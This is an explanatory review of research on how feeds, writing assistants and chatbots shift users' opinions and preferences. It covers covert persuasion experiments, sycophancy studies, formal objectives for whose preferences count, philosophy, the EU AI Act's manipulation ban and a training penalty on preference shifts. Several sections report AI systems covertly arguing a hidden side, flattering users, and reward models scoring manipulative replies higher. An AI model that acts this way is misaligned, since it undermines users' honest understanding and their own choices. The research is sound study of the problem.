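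Several differences help explain why X's feed changed opinions when the Meta experiments did not. The Meta experiments resemble switching X's algorithm off, which had no effect either. They also focused on polarisation, which didn't change on X, whereas X users changed their views on current events and priorities. Politics appeared to take up more of the feed on X, at about half of posts, although the two teams classified posts differently. X's algorithm also favoured conservative posts, and the shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, who were probably more open to them.

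Hostility between political parties can change when an experiment targets it. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which a browser extension moved posts hostile to the other party up or down in users' X feeds, and this changed how users felt about that party. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised.

None of this evidence confirms Russell's argument that algorithms push users to extremes to make their clicks more predictable. The X experiment shows that a feed designed by a platform can shift opinions within weeks, but not that the training goal rewarded the shift.

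### Writing assistants that favour one side

AI can also influence people by suggesting how to continue a sentence they are writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for or against social media.

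In a survey shortly afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Each assistant moved opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations towards the view it promoted. Most participants considered the suggestions balanced. Even when the assistant contradicted their opinion, only 30% noticed the imbalance.

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants for their opinions only after the writing task, because people who state an opinion beforehand may feel committed to it. They also asked what participants had thought before the task, and the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Users may therefore misremember what they used to think, which makes it unreliable to ask them whether a system has changed their views.

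A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, solved this problem by recording opinions weeks in advance. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments, with 2,582 participants in all:

- In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.
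- In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved from their earlier baseline towards the assistant's side, while the comparison group's did not.

Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, so developers can't assume that a warning label solves the problem. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions. These people chose not to accept any, so they may have differed from the rest, but their result suggests that the assistant can influence people even when they don't use its words.

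*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant shifted from searching their memory for ideas to judging and elaborating on the assistant's. If this is the mechanism, an assistant could shape an opinion as someone forms it, before they have found their own reasons. Psychologists have other explanations, such as people inferring what they believe from what they have just written, and the experiments were not designed to distinguish among these explanations.

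Neither study measured whether the shift lasted. Both had participants write about an issue the researchers chose, but someone drafting emails may go months without writing about an issue like the death penalty.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot, with web search and voice, running on the models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight more weeks:

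- One used a chatbot with instructions to argue subtly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.
- Another used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The last used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as part of the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Expressed as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point for the covert argument (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero) and 21 points for the open conversation (16.9 to 24.9).

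The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The researchers had chosen basic income, which was easier to bring up than most issues. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.04% for abortion.

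The rarity of persuasive messages explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert chatbot shifted the views of the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings for persuasion received over twice as many persuasive messages, but their views shifted no further. The messages were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

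A side experiment shows that hidden instructions to a chatbot could change people's opinions when they are paid to talk to it. During the first month, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to take a favourable view with some of them. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The result is one of the few in this literature with a retest, and it suggests that more than half of a covert shift can last three weeks.

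Open argument had a longer-lasting effect in a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). Short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Conspiracy theories are beliefs about the world, so this is better evidence that AI can durably correct what people believe than that it can change what they want. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of their open conversation immediately, so it is unknown how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

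The 1-point result is reassuring about a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions, but it is weaker evidence about a feedback loop. The chatbot followed a fixed instruction and learned nothing from its users' reactions. It also argued against what each person believed, whereas a chatbot trained on approval would more likely support those beliefs. Velez and colleagues did find a small sign of what such training might favor. When they used a public reward model to score replies to the same messages, the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones.

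Even though the persuasion was subtle, users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that optimised for retention would therefore have a reason to avoid this kind of influence, but that reason would not apply to influence that users enjoy.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Two sets of experiments on sycophancy examined influence that users enjoy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked with a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use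 it again.

This result comes close to showing the feedback loop, because the answers that influenced people also earned higher ratings. But those answers changed how each person judged a single quarrel and planned to deal with it. Finding out whether people came to care less about reconciliation in general would require asking them about other quarrels later.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinion, with 3,285 people and four topics. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people's beliefs had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

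The researchers found that one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. This suggests that developers could keep a chatbot warm without making users' views more extreme, provided that it presents facts from more than one side.

Both sets of experiments resemble Velez and colleagues' open conversation more than their eight weeks of ordinary use, because the researchers made sure a relevant conversation took place. But people bring their quarrels to chatbots unprompted, so occasions for this kind of influence may arise more often than occasions to discuss basic income.

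### Signs of influence in real conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to look for such influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude. The classifiers searched for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to a distorted picture of reality, to value judgements that are not authentically her own, or to actions that conflict with her values. Examples included Claude confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting her, passing moral judgement on a user's partner, and writing personal messages that a user apparently sent word for word.

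Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and the overall prevalence rose over time. Even at one in a thousand, a service with ten million conversations a day would have 10,000 severe cases daily.

Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. But when there were signs that a user had acted on the advice, ratings fell below the usual level for conversations involving distorted value judgements or actions, though not for those involving distorted beliefs about reality. People may regret sending a message that they let Claude write, but someone who has adopted a false belief has no reason to rate the conversation lower. Collecting ratings after users have had time for regret would therefore catch some harmful influence but miss influence that users never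 notice.

The study is observational and measures risk from the text of conversations. It had no comparison group and didn't measure users' values before or after, so it can't show how many users changed. Someone who asks a chatbot to judge her partner, for example, may have already made up her mind. The study's main contribution is to show which conversations researchers should examine in an experiment, and that training on approval ratings would push a model in the wrong direction in those conversations.

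### Does AI advice keep people within their existing tastes?

In June 2026, CBS News reported in *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences" and nudges people towards conventional choices. The research behind the story, *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), mostly concerns what AI agents choose on someone's behalf and doesn't measure whether the person's tastes change.

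The first study used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans had followed. Researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages that the same person followed and asked it to pick one. A generic version had no information about the person. A personalised version had the person's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Both versions picked pages that were more popular than random picks from the same pairs would have been. The personalised version favoured popular pages less than the generic one, but it narrowed the range of topics more.

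In the second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and generic and personalised AI agents chose for them from the same lists. The generic agent's choices were much more conventional than people's own, but more varied. The personalised agent's choices were less conventional than people's own and appealed to a narrower range of personalities, but covered about as wide a range of topics. Choices narrowed further when an agent picked one item at a time, or when it learned from the person's earlier choices of the same kind of item.

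One part of the second study tested whether AI ordering influenced people's choices. Some participants saw the items in random order, some in an order chosen by a generic ChatGPT, and some in an order personalised to them. Everyone could still browse all 150 items. The order made no significant difference to how varied their choices were, and only a small difference to how unusual they were. Matz and colleagues found that AI agents choose within a narrow range when people delegate to them, but they did not find that AI ordering narrowed people's own choices.

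Delegation could still change tastes over time. If an agent always books the kind of restaurant someone already likes, that person may never discover another kind. Testing this would require an experiment in which people let an agent choose for them for some months and then choose for themselves.

### The experiment that nobody has run

The study that comes closest to a complete feedback loop is about perception. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

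New participants then judged arrays themselves, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Before the interaction began, they chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. During it, they chose "sad" in an average of 56.3% of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that array. This rose to 61.4% in the last block. The bias did not grow when other people replaced the classifier.

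The amplification came partly from noise in the human answers. A classifier trained on accurate labels with a 3% bias reproduced that bias exactly. When the researchers made the labels random apart from the same 3% bias, it answered "sad" every time, because that was the only pattern left to learn. Preference data are noisy too, so a reward model might exaggerate a slight bias in raters' judgements in the same way, though the researchers did not test one.

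Glickman and Sharot completed every step of the loop except retraining the classifier on answers from the participants it had biased. We therefore don't know whether those answers would have made the classifier more biased, or whether it would then have biased the participants further. The task, judging faces, also had correct answers and little to do with what a person values.

Most experiments on real users measure opinions on particular issues over minutes or weeks. Opinions are easy to ask about, but they can change while deeper commitments stay the same, as on X, where users' views on Ukraine shifted but their partisanship did not. Few studies have tried to measure values, which would require finding out what people prioritize when things they care about conflict, across many situations, and repeating the questions over months or years. Platforms continually retrain their systems on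 data from users, but almost no published experiments compare what happens to people with and without that retraining.

A company could isolate the loop's effect by randomly dividing its users into three groups. One would use a system that retrains on that group's behaviour, another a copy frozen at the start, and the third a neutral system. The company would have to keep each group's data out of the other groups' training so that one group's behaviour didn't affect another group's system. Everyone would answer the same questions and choose from the same fixed list before, during and after the experiment, and all three groups would use the neutral system for the final weeks. Comparing the groups that used the retrained and frozen systems would show what retraining adds, and the final weeks would show how much of that effect lasts.

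## Deciding which preference changes are acceptable

An experiment can show that a system changed what people want, but not whether the change was wrong. A teacher who gets a pupil to love algebra and a casino host who gets a customer to love slot machines have both changed what someone wants. Some proposals for telling such cases apart judge the outcome by the person's preferences before or after the change. Others judge how the change came about.

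### When the earlier and the later person disagree

Because the 2024 framework of Carroll and colleagues gives each cognitive state θ its own reward function, any one version of a person can score everything that happens, including what happens after the person has changed. The best policy according to version θ is the one with the highest expected total

R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , for *H* steps in all

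A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every version of the person that the system could bring about. Bob's situation is ambiguous. The original Bob wants the system never to push conspiracy theories on him, even if he were to start believing them. The Bob who believes them wants the system always to push them, even if he were to stop believing.

Some preference changes create no ambiguity about which action is best. The user in an earlier example preferred inaction both before and after a push, so inaction is best whichever version of her does the scoring. When the two versions disagree about the best action, a developer has to decide which version's scores to use.

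### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight training goals, each of which settles the question differently.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold people to values they would have outgrown |
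| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have been without the system | May ignore the harm that the system's own influence does |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter the course of their preferences | Rules out good influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
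| Privileged reward | One version that the developer considers correct | Someone has to pick that version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the system could bring about, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward assumes that people judge best in hindsight, so it scores every step with R_θH, the person's reward function at the end. With Bob, this favours manipulation even at a horizon of one step. If the system pushes him, he becomes a believer and scores the push at 100. If it does nothing, he doesn't change and scores the inaction at 10. Real-time reward would have scored the push at −100, using Bob's original reward function. Carroll and colleagues regard standard RLHF as similar to final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get a higher reward if it wins raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving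 out information.

Natural-shift reward uses the preferences that the person would have had at each step if the system had done nothing:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Under natural-shift reward, if a user had a 30% chance of tiring of cooking by June anyway, the version of her that is tired of it gets 30% of the weight in June. This protects Bob, who would never have become a believer on his own. It fails in the clickbait example, where a trusting user scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8, but a disappointed one scores everything at 1. The user would have stayed trusting without clickbait, so natural-shift reward keeps using her trusting scores. Three clickbait stories then total 24 points and three news stories total 15, although the real user, disappointed after the first clickbait story, would give the clickbait only 8 + 1 + 1 = 10.

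Constrained real-time reward closes this gap by allowing only policies under which each possible course of people's preferences is as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. Among these, the system picks the policy that people rate highest as they go along. This rules out the clickbait, but it also rules out a tutor whose pupils come to enjoy mathematics, unless they would have done so without the tutor. Changing people may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

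With privileged reward, the developer picks one version of the person, θ*, and scores everything by that version's preferences. The most ambitious form of this idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), uses what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Nobody can ask these idealized people what they want, so a developer who claims to serve them is relying on a guess.

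#### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about expects to do at least as well as under inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total according to version θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one for which no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for the rest. The test allows influence as long as no version the person might become would object to the policy.

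In practice, at least one version of the person usually objects. The original Bob scores each push at −100 instead of 10, a loss of 110 points, so he vetoes any policy that includes one. More powerful systems also face more vetoes. If an assistant could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that version of Bob can veto lessons in checking sources, even if the assistant never creates him. Inaction always passes, because a policy only has to be at least as good as inaction. Kanwal and Tran object that the test would therefore often recommend inaction in real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is very conservative, but suggest that if nothing else passes, the developer should reconsider whether to build the system.

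The test can also be too permissive. In one of the paper's examples, a man always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for, so he wants two units but drinks one. A system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This policy passes the test because every version of him prefers two units to one. But his own rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5 per step, since he is anxious and still missing his target. The test doesn't capture this drop because each version of him compares the amounts he drinks while his own level of worry stays fixed.

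### Derek, who would hate being a poet

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life and would stay in it only with constant encouragement. In the paper's model, Derek the poet scores each step of that life at −10. Suppose that ambitious Derek would score the same step at 10, and that both would score his present life at 0.

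Optimizing initial reward makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, because it counts the 10 points from ambitious Derek at every step. Natural-shift reward does the same, since he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant. Neither objective counts his current preferences once he is writing poems. Privileging ambitious Derek has the same effect, and it also eliminates the version of him that the developer meant to serve.

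Final reward produces the oddest plan, in which the assistant encourages Derek until the last step and then stops. He drops poetry, his old ambition returns, and he now approves of years that he hated at the time.

Under real-time reward, constrained real-time reward and the veto test, the AI system leaves Derek alone. Carroll and colleagues consider this the better result, though they admit that readers may disagree. Derek wanted to write even if it made him less happy, and a good friend might have helped him.

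Another of the paper's examples shows that a more sophisticated formula would not end such disagreements. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. After exercising, she has energy and wants the nudges, even on days when she will be tired. Her scores before and after the change are the same as Bob's. Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only these scores must treat them alike.

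Carroll and colleagues agree in principle that the model should include whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that anyone could list every relevant fact and get people to score it. The developer of an exercise app can simply decide that nudges are fine, but the developer of a general assistant faces too many kinds of preference change to settle them one at a time.

### What philosophers have argued

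Philosophers have debated whose preferences should count since long before AI assistants existed, and have looked for reasons that the scores leave out.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive: people stop wanting what they cannot have, without being aware of the process. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, and with learning from experience. One sign of adaptation is that the preference reverses when the options return. A preference learned from experience may persist, as when someone who has tried both city and country life prefers the city and still does after moving back to the country. Developers of an assistant or a feed could check for adaptation by temporarily widening a user's narrow selection and seeing whether they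 still like what they were shown before.

Martha Nussbaum was concerned with people who had adapted to injustice. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for less pay than the men and did not protest, because she thought that was just how things were. If we judged Jayamma's situation by her satisfaction, we would find nothing wrong. Nussbaum argued that we should instead check whether people have certain central capabilities, such as bodily health, freedom from violence and the ability to plan their own lives. An assistant that soothed a woman in a violent marriage until she was content would fail this test, even though she would rate it highly.

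The list could be paternalistic, since someone has to decide what goes on it. Nussbaum answered that it should guarantee people real opportunities without forcing anyone to take them. An assistant could make sure the woman knows how to leave and where to get help, and still respect her decision to stay.

The example of Derek adapts a passage in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He no longer wants this, but if past desires matter as much as present ones, he now has a strong reason to write poems. That seems absurd, so Parfit concluded that there is a problem with giving equal weight to all of a person's desires, regardless of when the person has them. By this reasoning, an assistant shouldn't hold people to goals they have abandoned.

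Another of Parfit's cases suggests that some abandoned desires should still count. A young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks. Parfit thought that she could reasonably feel bound to the young man, who can no longer release her. Alice made a similar request when she told her assistant to refuse any later order for unhealthy food. An assistant could treat such an explicit instruction as binding while letting other old preferences lapse. But Alice's assistant also talked her out of her goal, and the argument for ignoring abandoned desires is much weaker when the one ignoring them caused the person to abandon them.

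L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions whether people can judge a change in advance. Suppose you could become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so tell you they love it. You can't know what it would be like for you until you do it. Being bitten also changes what a person enjoys, so your friends' enthusiasm doesn't show that you should want it now. Paul argued that having a child is similar, and that people can't make such choices rationally by comparing how the two lives would feel. They can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. If an assistant asks Derek to rate a poet's life in advance, he therefore has to answer with little idea of what that life would be like for him. The assistant could instead offer him a month of writing, tell him how others fared, and leave the choice to him.

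Richard Pettigrew thinks that people can still calculate. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who have to decide together, and takes a weighted average of what each one values. If ambitious Derek has weight *w* and Derek the poet has 1 − *w*, each step of a poet's life is worth

10*w* − 10(1 − *w*) = 20*w* − 10

so the assistant should encourage him only if *w* is above one half. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting their weights, and suggests that selves who share more with the present one may deserve more. The method needs scores that mean the same thing to each self, which Carroll and colleagues doubt anyone can obtain. It also needs a rule about selves that the system creates. If future selves had weight simply because they will exist, a system could gain votes for a change by making it.

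### Judging how the change came about

A change of values may also change the standard for judging it. Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* starts from this difficulty, but we can still ask whether the process was legitimate. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley has no view about jazz at first, but a recommender system keeps showing jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

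Daniel, Elsa and Finley all end up with the same taste, so Ammann distinguishes their cases by how far each person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult worked to prevent Elsa from stopping. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, and the feed made money for the company and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

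A developer can apply this standard without deciding whether jazz is good for people. The developer can check whether the user asked for the change or at least knew about it, whether she can switch it off, and whether doing so restores what she had before. On X, users who switched off the algorithm still followed the accounts it had led them to, so switching it off reversed less of its effect than it seemed to.

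Some good changes require giving up the option to reverse them, as when someone enters a treatment programme that makes leaving difficult. Ammann accepts that the standard will sometimes rule out changes that everyone involved would welcome, and considers this worthwhile to avoid much worse changes. The series also warns that AI systems should not block legitimate changes, so a system that froze everyone's present values would fail too.

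#### Five conditions

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* combines judgements of process and outcome. The system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that meet five conditions:

- **Inner coherence.** People have momentary wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values. The system may not set these against one another too much. If D measures their disagreement at each step, then Σ γᵗDₜ ≤ ε, where γ can give distant conflict less weight and ε is the amount the developer tolerates.
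- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back with the preferences they have at the end, people should find little that they would rather have changed.
- **Bounded influence.** The distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline must stay below one limit at each step and another in total.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The expected error in factual beliefs that shape the person's preferences may not increase. Moral disagreement doesn't count as error.
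- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Unlike the veto test, these conditions could permit a good tutor, because Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline in education to be a human tutor instead of no tutor. They also distinguish beliefs from preferences, so a warning about the sugar in Alice's smoothie would count in a system's favour.

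The assistant that soothed Alice into accepting fast food shows how much each condition contributes. Reflective endorsement doesn't rule out the change in her preferences, because she is content at the end. Inner coherence may even improve, because weakening her concern for her health removed its conflict with her cravings. Epistemic integrity rules out the change only if the soothing made her underestimate the danger. Bounded influence would rule out a large shift in what she cares about, whether or not she approved of it afterwards. Empowerment might rule out the change if her original request had left the assistant unsure what she wanted.

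Bounded influence also has a gap, because its formula compares averages. If a developer averaged over all users, a feed that moved half of them to the left and half to the right could appear to have no effect. The developer would need to apply the limit to each person, or at least to each group.

Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch. They do not say how large the limits should be, and they acknowledge that other conditions might be just as defensible. They also acknowledge that limiting influence can be wrong when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, which was Nussbaum's point about Jayamma.

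### Can approval count if the system produced it?

Final reward and reflective endorsement both depend on the person's approval after they have changed. Ignoring that approval would be a mistake, because people who learned to read as children are glad they did, even though they could not have understood beforehand what they were agreeing to. But approval alone does not show that a change was acceptable, since Bob the conspiracy theorist is also glad he changed.

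Approval is informative to the extent that people would have withheld it if the change had been bad for them. In terms of probability,

odds that the change was good, after approval = odds before × P(approval | good change) / P(approval | bad change)

Suppose a teacher's former pupils approve 90% of the time when the change was good for them and 30% of the time when it was bad. If good and bad changes are equally likely to begin with, a pupil's approval raises the chance that the change was good from 50% to 75%. Now suppose a chatbot has learned to win approval 95% of the time whether the change was good or bad. Approval then leaves the chance at 50%. Training a system on approval pushes it towards winning approval regardless of whether the change was good, which is a reason to keep the approval data used to judge a system out of its training.

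Other precautions can make approval more informative, though none is sufficient. A developer can ask people whether they approve weeks after they stop using the system, when the mood of a conversation has worn off, but this will still miss influence they never notice. A developer can also explain how the system influenced them and ask whether they still approve, but in the experiments with biased writing assistants, such explanations did not undo the shift in opinion.

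Agreement beforehand, unlike later approval, comes from preferences that the change hasn't yet affected. Diana could tell her trainer, on a day when she is neither tired nor elated, to nudge her for a month and then ask again. A record of that request is also more reliable than her memory, since the writing assistants changed what people thought they used to believe. Like Paul, Diana may not know what she is agreeing to, but a short trial with a review at the end reduces the harm if she is wrong.

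### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI, but the ban is about harmful decisions, not changed preferences as such. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
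2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm threshold excludes much of the influence that researchers have measured. A feed that gives someone a taste for videos about restaurant feuds has probably not harmed them significantly. The chatbot that encouraged a pharmacist to steal medication and sell it comes much closer to the threshold, but she was already considering the theft, so a regulator would still have to show that the chatbot distorted her decision. A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age,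 disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not list gullibility or overdependence on a chatbot, the traits of the users whom that chatbot learned to target.

The Commission's reading is stricter about intent. According to its guidelines, the ban can apply even if no human meant the system to manipulate anyone, as when a system learns manipulative techniques because they exploit RLHF. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban doesn't require intent. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulative behaviour if the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards before release, so a developer who trains on users' ratings without testing for manipulation would struggle to use this exception.

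The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, so a company can study manipulation in simulated users. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The manipulation ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor were due to begin enforcing the Act's prohibitions on 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, but the manipulation ban remains in force.

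The scope of the ban is still uncertain. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The Court could decide that "purposefully manipulative" requires more than a technique that a system learned in training.

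## Building a penalty on preference shifts

A developer who has decided which preference changes are unacceptable still has to train a system that avoids them. One option is to remove the system's incentive to change people, as path-specific objectives try to do. Another is to keep engagement in the training goal and lower the score of any policy that moves preferences too far. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues worked out such a penalty and tested it in simulation. The procedure has five steps:

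1. Fit a model of how preferences change to records of what a platform showed people and what they chose.
2. Use the model to simulate users under a new recommender before deploying it.
3. Choose some preference changes to trust, called "safe shifts".
4. Measure how far the simulated changes are from the safe ones.
5. Train the recommender on engagement minus that distance.

### Learning from clicks how people change

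The method describes items and preferences with lists of numbers. An item *x* has one number for each feature, and a user's preferences at step *t*, written uₜ, say how much she values each feature. Her engagement with an item is

uₜ · x

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If a cooking video is (1, 0) and a video about restaurant feuds is (0, 1), a user with preferences (1, 0) gets 1 from the cooking video and 0 from the feud.

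A platform can't observe uₜ. It has only the slate, which is the list of items it showed, and the item that the user picked. A choice model connects the two, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows it:

P(user picks x) ∝ share of the slate that is like x × e^(β × uₜ · x)

Here β sets how reliably the cooking fan picks what she values most. When offered an even mix of cooking and feuds, she picks cooking 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% if β is 4.

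The next step is to train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict a user's next preferences from her past slates and choices. Nobody has a record of true preferences to train it on, so the training uses her next choice instead:

P(next choice) = Σ_u P(next choice | u, next slate) × P(u | history)

The sum runs over every set of preferences *u* she might have. The network supplies the last term, and training adjusts it until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. To predict well across many users, the network has to learn how slates change preferences. The recommender simulations described earlier mostly relied on hand-written rules for how preferences change, whereas this method needs only an assumption about how people choose.

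### Simulating users under a feed that doesn't exist yet

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program starts from a user's real history. The network estimates her preferences, the new recommender picks a slate, and the program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities. It then adds the slate and the choice to her history as if they had happened, and repeats the process. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of what she will want later.

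This forecast starts from users whose preferences an earlier recommender may already have changed. A second network therefore estimates a user's initial preferences from her later behaviour. A third uses that estimate to predict how her preferences would have developed if she had seen a different feed from the start. The penalty depends on both networks because it compares how one person's preferences develop under two feeds.

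### Safe shifts and the distance from them

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define harmful changes. They name a few changes that they trust, and treat anything far from those as suspect. Their experiments use two:

- No change at all, so that the user keeps her initial preferences u₀.
- The change that would happen under a random feed. They call this a "natural preference shift", and its preferences are written uₜ^rand here.

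Ideally, a natural shift would be the way someone's preferences change when she can see all available content and has time to absorb it. Nobody can collect data on such a person. A random feed is a partial substitute, since the recommender at least doesn't choose what appears in it. Whether natural shifts deserve any moral authority is a separate dispute.

The distance between a policy π and a safe shift is

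D(π, safe) = Σₜ E[ uₜ^π · xₜ − uₜ^safe · xₜ ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step *t* under the policy, uₜ^π is what she prefers by then, uₜ^safe is what she would have preferred under the safe shift, and E is the average over simulated runs. D is large when she enjoys items that her unsteered self would not have enjoyed.

D differs from an ordinary distance in two ways. It counts only the items she picks, so a feed that put her off jazz and then never showed her any would incur no penalty for the change. D can also be negative, when her picks suit her unsteered preferences better than her current ones. The paper notes that other measures could replace D.

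### The penalised training goal

The full goal is engagement minus a weighted distance from each safe shift, with weights ν₁ and ν₂ (nu):

Σₜ E[ uₜ^π · xₜ ] − ν₁ D(π, initial) − ν₂ D(π, random)

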